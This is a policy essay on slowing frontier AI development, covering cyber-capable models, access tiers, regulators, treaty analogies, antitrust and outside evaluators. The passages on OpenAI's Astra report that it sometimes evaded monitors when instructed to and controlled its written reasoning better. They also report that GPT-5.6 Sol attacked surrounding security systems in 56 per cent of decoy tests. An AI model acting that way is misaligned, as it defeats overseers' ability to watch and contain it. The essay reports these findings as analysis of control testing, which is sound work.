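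In October, disclosures of critical flaws became so frequent that people called the month Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when AI's cyber risks started to become real. He also thought it might mean the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. However, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether the system was working, because a disclosure can follow either an attack or a defender's discovery.

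Narrow access leaves most organisations without the best tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasts Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's decision to offer a less capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to far more people. Hospitals, local governments and small security firms were unlikely to be among Anthropic's first partners. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It added about 150 partners in June, bringing the total to about 200, at most one in a thousand of those in need. This count understates the protection, however, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many others use. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

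Anthropic says it later widened access, and that since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include its most capable models with weaker blocking of cyber requests. The change came six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This timing fits the idea that restrictions should loosen as attackers catch up, though Anthropic may not have chosen the date for that reason.

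### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, has a level called Critical for the most dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them.
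- Given only a broad goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights, isolated test environments and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and released it two days later.

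OpenAI released Astra, a Critical model, because it had limited who could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. The public version refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitors risky accounts. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme.

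OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, and Red gives them models trained for security work. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, carried out 95 per cent of the advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 2 per cent with Blue access and 1.5 per cent without it.

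OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after pausing some work on Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes the contrast and adds that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. The two decisions are consistent if the aim is to help defenders, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was below the Critical threshold and only approved users could have it. They look inconsistent to someone who thinks a model is safer if it refuses more.

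Whether Astra was secure when OpenAI released it depends on what "secure" means. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol and applied age limits more consistently, which is progress on cyber defence and consumer safety. The evidence on control was mixed. Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably, but it was better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Someone who wants better monitoring before the next model could call the release a step backwards. For weight security, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well that would stop a thief.

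### What public bodies can require

Governments have assigned work on these dangers to different bodies. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute CAISI four months later. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK institute tests what AI can do in cyber security, biology and chemistry, how autonomously it behaves, how well its safeguards work and how it influences people. The institute has no legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and can only publish its findings and advise the government and developers.

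The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers but a narrower concern, which is unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC also enforces privacy rules for children under 13. It can act against a company that misleads customers about a chatbot or loses their data, but it has no general mandate over how capable an unreleased model may be.

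The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people by exploiting their age. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce society-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model.

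| Body | Cyber defence | Weight security | Consumer safety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Test and advise | Advise | Mostly outside their remit | Test and advise |
| FTC | Only where customers suffer | Only where customers suffer | Investigate and enforce | Only where customers suffer |
| EU AI Act | Binding duties for the most powerful models | Binding duty to protect them | Bans and product rules | Binding duties for the most powerful models |

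The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap for control, since AI that speeds up AI research may stay inside the company for months.

The US government has another power, export control, that it can use much more abruptly. Anthropic reported that the government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a broad order shuts out defenders along with attackers, which advocates of a head start want to avoid. It does not by itself stop the developer from training the next model.

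### How a company's position shapes its definition

A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold takes on duties that its rivals do not yet have. OpenAI had to isolate Astra's training, pause work that did not meet its new standards, monitor the model throughout and refuse some paying customers' requests. A follower with the same policy and a weaker model would have none of those duties and could sell its model freely, even if the model gave children dreadful advice.

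A leader in this position has reason to want common cyber thresholds, because any rival that caught up would then have the same duties. A follower just below the threshold would rather keep the thresholds voluntary, or define security by consumer harm, because a leader with hundreds of millions of users would be responsible for more of that harm. Meta doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because strict product rules could hurt its consumer business more than a cyber threshold would.

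Restricted access can also earn money. Anthropic says its partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free use runs out. A leader that argues for giving defenders access first is therefore also arguing for a rule that lets it sell its best model while the public waits. The argument may still be right, and the 10,000 flaws are good evidence for it, but rivals will notice that the leader benefits.

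A company cannot offer tiered access to a model once it has published the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that requires certain companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. That requirement does not cover purely internal use, and criminals would ignore it. A rule that only vetted defenders may use a model's full cyber abilities would in effect ban Moonshot from publishing the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI could comply by changing who gets which version.

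### A model that finds flaws but does not harm its users

Suppose a developer trains a model that finds software flaws better than any human expert. The model refuses to help with fraud, keeps users' data private, treats minors appropriately and works reliably. A consumer regulator would probably not object to it, because any harm would fall on people whose systems attackers used it to break into, rather than on its users.

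For cyber defence, the developer should offer the full model to vetted defenders and a weaker version to the public. The developer should continue training as long as followers do.

Protecting a model's weights from theft might require delaying the model first. Suppose attackers will have an equal model in six months whatever the developer does, so defenders have a six-month head start unless the model is stolen. A six-week delay would shorten that head start by a quarter, while a theft would end it at once. On this measure alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. A developer with decent protection could hardly expect so large a reduction from six weeks. But a thief could also use the model to build better ones, and this measure doesn't count that harm.

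Control is harder to judge, because a model that finds flaws in other people's software can also find them in the systems that contain it. Good behaviour towards customers is not enough evidence that it will stay contained. OpenAI uses decoy tests for this, giving a model very hard tasks and watching whether it attacks the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. The developer in this example should run such tests during training, use the model internally only under monitoring, and stop if it fails them, even though defenders would then have to wait.

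If the model passes, the best option is to combine vetted access with a restricted public version. The restrictions should be temporary, because once attackers have an equally good model, withholding the full version mainly hurts defenders without vetted access. AISI's range of four to seven months is a sensible time to review them, and the developer could lift them earlier if the owners of the most important software have repaired it.

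If the follower publishes its weights when it catches up with the leader, all defenders lose their head start. They need the follower to hold back just when it can finally offer a model as good as the leader's. By then the leader has been selling its model to defenders for months, so waiting would require a sacrifice from the follower that the leader has largely avoided. The follower is unlikely to wait unless it gets something in return.

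## Terms that unequal competitors could both accept

A leader and a follower will sign the same agreement only if each expects to do better with it than without it. In the bargaining game, the leader insisted on equal rates and the follower on a common ceiling. Governments have faced similar problems in limiting warships, nuclear tests and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and each time at least some unequal parties agreed on terms.

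### Fixed ratios

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in proportion to one another. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each keep 175,000 tons. With a few exceptions, the parties also stopped building capital ships for ten years.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. American codebreakers had also been reading Japan's telegrams, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would accept 60 per cent if pressed.

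The race in battleships stopped, and the navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on their number, so navies built many close to the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers too. Japan still resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. From 1937 the limits no longer applied to it.

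The closest equivalent in AI is a fixed ratio of computing power for research. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 5:3 ratio would keep the leader about two and a half months ahead. The top American companies would be very unlikely to give up their present 16:1 advantage for that lead, and Chinese developers would be very unlikely to commit to staying at 16:1. A 4:1 ratio could be a compromise. It would keep the leader six and a half months ahead, or less if the follower also drafts behind the leader.

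A ratio would be harder to maintain for chips than for battleships, which took years to build and which anyone could count in harbour. A new chip may do the work of several old ones, and better methods get more out of every chip. Developers would also look for whatever the ratio left out, as navies did with cruisers. A ratio for pretraining, for example, would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

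Japan's compensation is the more useful part of the precedent. A leader in AI could offer a follower early access to its best model for cyber defence, or share its tools for testing and monitoring models. Chinese developers would probably value chips most. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation, so he would withhold the concession most likely to persuade them.

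In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, public policy specialist Aditya Sinha sees a contradiction in wanting to slow AI down while widening the lead over China. He draws on the race model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in which a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. In the bargaining game, however, losing chips would make a follower more willing to accept poor terms, because it would do worse without a deal. Both can be true. Export controls may get a follower to negotiate, but one that signs only because it is weak has a strong reason to leave when it is stronger, as Japan did.

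### A ban on what the leaders need least

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests. As The New Indian Express explains, other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from a distance but could not detect one underground.

The choice also suited the three signatories, which had already tested hundreds of weapons in the open and could continue underground. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign because neither had a hydrogen bomb yet and both wanted atmospheric tests to develop one. China exploded its first nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued such tests until 1980, while France continued until 1974. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout,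 because the signatories had caused almost all of it, but it hardly slowed the arms race.

In AI, a ban on publishing the weights of models with strong cyber abilities would work in much the same way. A breach would be obvious to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose nothing under the ban, but Moonshot, which publishes its weights, would have the same reason to refuse as France and China had.

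A ban can avoid this problem if neither side wants what it forbids. An agreement not to help anyone make biological weapons is the obvious example. A ban on full recursive self-improvement comes close, since no developer can do it yet. The leader would still give up more than the follower, because it will be able to do it first, but that might help persuade the follower to agree.

One capable follower's refusal to join would matter much more to an AI agreement than to a nuclear test ban. Fallout adds up, so a treaty that stopped most of the tests prevented most of the harm. But a single developer outside an AI agreement could cause the whole disaster.

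### Later deadlines for those behind

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could meet each deadline ten years later. In 1990 the parties added a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and China and India joined the protocol within two years. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

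Suppose an AI agreement gave followers a grace period too. In the usual example, the follower is six months behind. The leader slows to half speed at once, and the follower continues at normal speed until the grace period ends. The last column uses Gan's formula for a follower that learns from the leader.

| Grace period | Gap when it ends, follower works alone | Gap when it ends, follower drafts |
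|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.9 months |
| 12 months | None | 3 months |

Negotiators stuck between equal rates and a common ceiling could bargain over the length of this period, which can take any value in between.

Ending the grace period on a fixed date is risky, however. A country that used CFCs for ten more years added a little to a worldwide total, but a follower advancing quickly during a grace period might reach a dangerous level of capability. It would be safer for the agreement to end the grace period at a set level of capability. That level could be the leader's capability on the day of signing, and the speed limit would apply to every developer above it.

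The leader would slow down immediately. The follower would reach the line in month 6, when the leader was three months of normal progress past it, and would then slow down too. The capability gap would have halved, from six months to three. But at half speed the follower would need six months to cover that distance, so the leader's calendar lead would still be six months, as it was before the deal. If the follower works alone, the calendar lead stays the same for any speed limit and any initial gap, because both developers go through the same stages at the same speeds, one a fixed time after the other. A follower that drafts would reach the line in the eighth month.

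The line looks like the best compromise between the two original positions. Equal rates doubled the leader's calendar lead to twelve months, and the common ceiling eliminated it. Under the line, the leader has the market above its present level to itself for as long as it would have without a slowdown, and the follower can offer today's best capabilities as soon as it could have without one. The compromise would disappoint a follower that hoped to overtake and a leader that hoped to widen the gap.

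The effect of Amodei's proposed waiting period for "frontier" models depends on how "frontier" is defined. If it always refers to the most capable models in existence, the waiting period doesn't apply to a follower until it has caught up, which would take twelve months against a leader moving at half speed. If it refers to a fixed level of capability, the leader keeps its six-month lead. The parties would probably fight hard over this definition.

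The protocol's other incentives are harder to copy. Chemical companies could make money from substitutes for CFCs, but nobody sells a safe substitute for more capable AI. The threat of trade restrictions worked because outsiders had something to lose. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it could only offer to relax that policy if China joined. Cheating would also be harder to find, because AI training doesn't leave a trace in the air as CFCs do. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were too high, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China by sampling the air.

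### Who would be bound, and by what

Published proposals for limiting AI range from rules for a few American companies to a treaty that would stop frontier training everywhere.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What a follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's ladder, first step | Narrow, plainly dangerous uses | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Nothing it should want |
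| Second step | Release of untested models | The same | Quick releases |
| Third step | The speed of recursive self-improvement | The same | Speed, once AI does much of its research |
| Fourth step | The overall rate of development | The same | Under a full pause, the chance to catch up |
| Rice's freeze | Training and release of new models | The United States and China | The chance to catch up |
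| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | American companies first, then countries that join a treaty | Nothing until it joins |
| Amodei's law | Frontier training, internal use and release | Frontier companies under US law | Nothing until it reaches the frontier |

Amodei's ladder of international agreements follows a principle from his September essay, quoted by NPR, that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. A ban on AI-made biological weapons passes this test easily, because breaking it would give a country little advantage over its rivals that it could not gain by other means. Joint testing before release, perhaps by a global standards body, also carries little military risk. A full pause carries a great deal of risk, so it would need ironclad verifiability.

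The speed limit in between is disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei argues that such a limit gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", and he compares it with Cold War limits on missiles. The New Indian Express answers that satellites could count missiles but that nobody has built a way to measure the speed of AI research. The missile treaties also had a loophole. The first of them froze the number of launchers in 1972, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile, much as the navies had turned to cruisers.

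Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate a freeze. According to NPR, both countries would stop training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot overtake human control. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would accept it only if it cared more about safety than about catching up. The two governments would also disagree about when to end it. China would have a reason to declare the problem solved early, while the United States, being ahead, would lose little by continuing to find faults.

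The AI Futures Project would begin with a pause and negotiate afterwards. In August the group set out four options for the United States, starting with a government order to temporarily stop improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It thought the government could do this with almost no preparation. In December Lifland argued that pausing soon would also help diplomacy by showing China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, modeled on either Plan A or Plan S. It would resume improving models only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down as well.

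Plan S, published in November 2025, is a complete draft treaty. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Leading developers in both countries passed that limit long ago, so neither side could train a successor to its present models. Members would also track AI chips and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until people know how to build it safely. Plan S acknowledges that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets but considers a race more dangerous.

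If the leader pauses before negotiating, the follower gets what it most wants without giving anything in return. Lifland can reasonably accept this if he is right that America's lead is far too short for the slowdown needed to make risk very low. Publishing an end date for the pause would preserve some of the pressure on China to sign an agreement.

In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium. Amodei calls any pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. A leader that would refuse even that pause has reasons other than protecting its lead.

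Amodei's proposed law would bind only frontier companies. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Cohere and other smaller developers would be exempt from most of the law's duties until they caught up. The law would therefore resemble the fixed line, if Congress wrote a fixed level into it.

### The case against an agreement

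President Trump has said that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express, and said on a visit to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government that believes this has the least possible room for an agreement, because any chance of losing outweighs the benefit of caution.

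He has nevertheless accepted some limits on the industry. He signed the White House accord in September, and his government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither measure slows AI development. The first US–China agreements are therefore more likely to cover incidents and dangerous uses than the pace of development.

The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that industries generally obtain regulation and run it for their own benefit. Sinha applies this to AI in The New Indian Express, arguing that requiring a certificate for models with certain abilities would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the rule takes effect. He also reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped a plan for an industry regulator in August by telephoning President Trump, because they thought it would entrench the top three companies. But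 he thinks the theory doesn't fully fit, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies do not usually control an authority that is punishing them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks the present race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he objects to who would set the pace. Anthropic was winning when Amodei wrote his essay and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports deliberate pacing but warns against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Both objections are more about who writes the rules than about the rules themselves, so a legislature could meet them without weakening any limit.

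David Sacks relies on liability instead. He argues that a company already has a reason to be careful if it pays for the damage its models do. But the agents in the July attack harmed a company that was not OpenAI's customer, and courts award damages only after the harm. Nobody could pay for or insure against a global catastrophe. Liability is therefore a poor replacement for a limit, though it would be useful alongside one.

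Critics in China object to being left out. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. The complaint is predictable, but Japan, unlike China, took part in the talks when naval limits were negotiated in Washington in 1922. India and other countries behind the top two have a related worry, because every measure that slows China also slows them.

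If ChinaTalk is right that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead without eliminating it, the United States doesn't need China's agreement to slow down moderately. This is the best answer to the claim that a slowdown would let China take the lead, but it depends on how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones closely, which is uncertain.

The argument also changes what the United States can ask for, because a leader that can safely slow down alone does not have to offer concessions to get the follower's consent. China would still have a reason to sign if American law set limits that Congress could tighten once China joined. The United States would gain the time it can safely take now, and China could get a further American slowdown only by slowing down too.

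### What antitrust law allows

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

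Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They cite Amodei's essay and the same-day replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis. They also cite the employees' July statement, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). When the suit became public, no court had ruled on the claims or allowed the four plaintiffs to represent anyone else, and the companies did not immediately comment.

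The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering their benefits, because they leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society claimed that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

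A private deal in which every developer works at half speed would look very much like a limit on output, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made one. Several executives have agreed in public that progress should be slower. That is weak evidence of a deal, especially since none of them named a rate. Private talks about actual limits would put the companies at much greater legal risk, and anyone who wins such a suit can recover three times the damage.

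The plaintiffs do not object when a company slows down on its own, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also have no problem with companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. The complaint therefore does not cover Anthropic's training delay, its 14-day waiting period, or the appeals to government that Amodei, Altman and Brockman published on 30 November.

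Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work on safety. He is right about anything one company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or monitoring its agents, but the shared limits that he and Brockman later requested would need a law or an exemption.

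Followers would be better off with the law than with a waiver. A waiver would let the leading companies settle the terms among themselves, which Cohere objects to, whereas smaller companies can lobby Congress and comment on a draft rule. But legislation is slow, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. They could safely start with measurement. Agreeing on common test data for perplexity, for example, limits nobody's output, and a later law could refer to it.

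### What embedded evaluators can see

Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. In September Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

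On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

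Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval but see less than METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

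The exclusion of architecture is the most important gap between the promise and the result. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it generally tries to share such details if there is a good enough reason and after internal approval. thezvi concludes that the companies have not fully kept the promise because they have intellectual property to hide. The exclusion may not matter much for a compute cap, since an evaluator can add up the hours chips ran without knowing a model's design. It matters more for judging whether a developer has trained a new model or only extended an old one.

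The other weakness is independence. Anthropic says evaluators must have no financial or operational dependence on the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and compares them with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners are chosen by the regulator and work for it, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. Sacks has pointed out that Anthropic and METR share investors and staff. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says outside audits remain "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments. METR did criticise Anthropic's August risk report, so the arrangement can produce unwelcome findings, but a rival relying on it would still want a say in choosing the evaluators.

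Most of the limits would be impossible to enforce between competitors without somebody inside.

| Limit | Can a rival check it from outside? | Can an embedded evaluator check it? | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Yes | Yes | Calling an ordinary delay a pause |
| Ban on publishing weights | Yes | Not needed | An anonymous leak |
| Fixed ratio of total computing power | Roughly, from data centres and chip sales | Yes, for declared chips | Rented or smuggled chips |
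| No large training run between two dates | Hardly | Yes | Starting a small run early and expanding it |
| Delay from a planned date | No | Only with the schedule in advance | Moving the planned date forward |
| Waiting period | No | Yes, from records of internal use | Many small improvements |
| AI R&D compute cap | No | Yes, from computing records | Recording research as customer service |
| Capability ceiling | Only for released models | Yes, with access to base models | Hiding a model or its abilities |
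| Ban on dangerous uses | No | Partly, by testing safeguards | Secret work outside the company |

The New Indian Express writes that, to outsiders, a data centre training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because large training runs draw electricity in a recognisable pattern. But measuring the pattern requires instruments at the site, which a true outsider would not have.

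Based on the table, limits that need an evaluator are better suited to competition between American companies, because a law could require every frontier developer to admit an evaluator whom a public agency appoints and pays. A waiting period or compute cap that applies above a fixed threshold would also keep monitoring light for followers, who would only have to show that they were below the threshold until they came close to it.

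The United States and China would find it much harder to accept evaluators from each other. Foreigners working inside Anthropic or DeepSeek would look like spies to either government. The two countries could begin by monitoring what each can see from outside, such as releases, published weights and the rough size of data centres, and by exchanging incident reports. These steps would not limit the use of AI in AI research. To do that, they would need inspectors whom both governments trust, or devices that measure how chips are being used without revealing the models that run on them.
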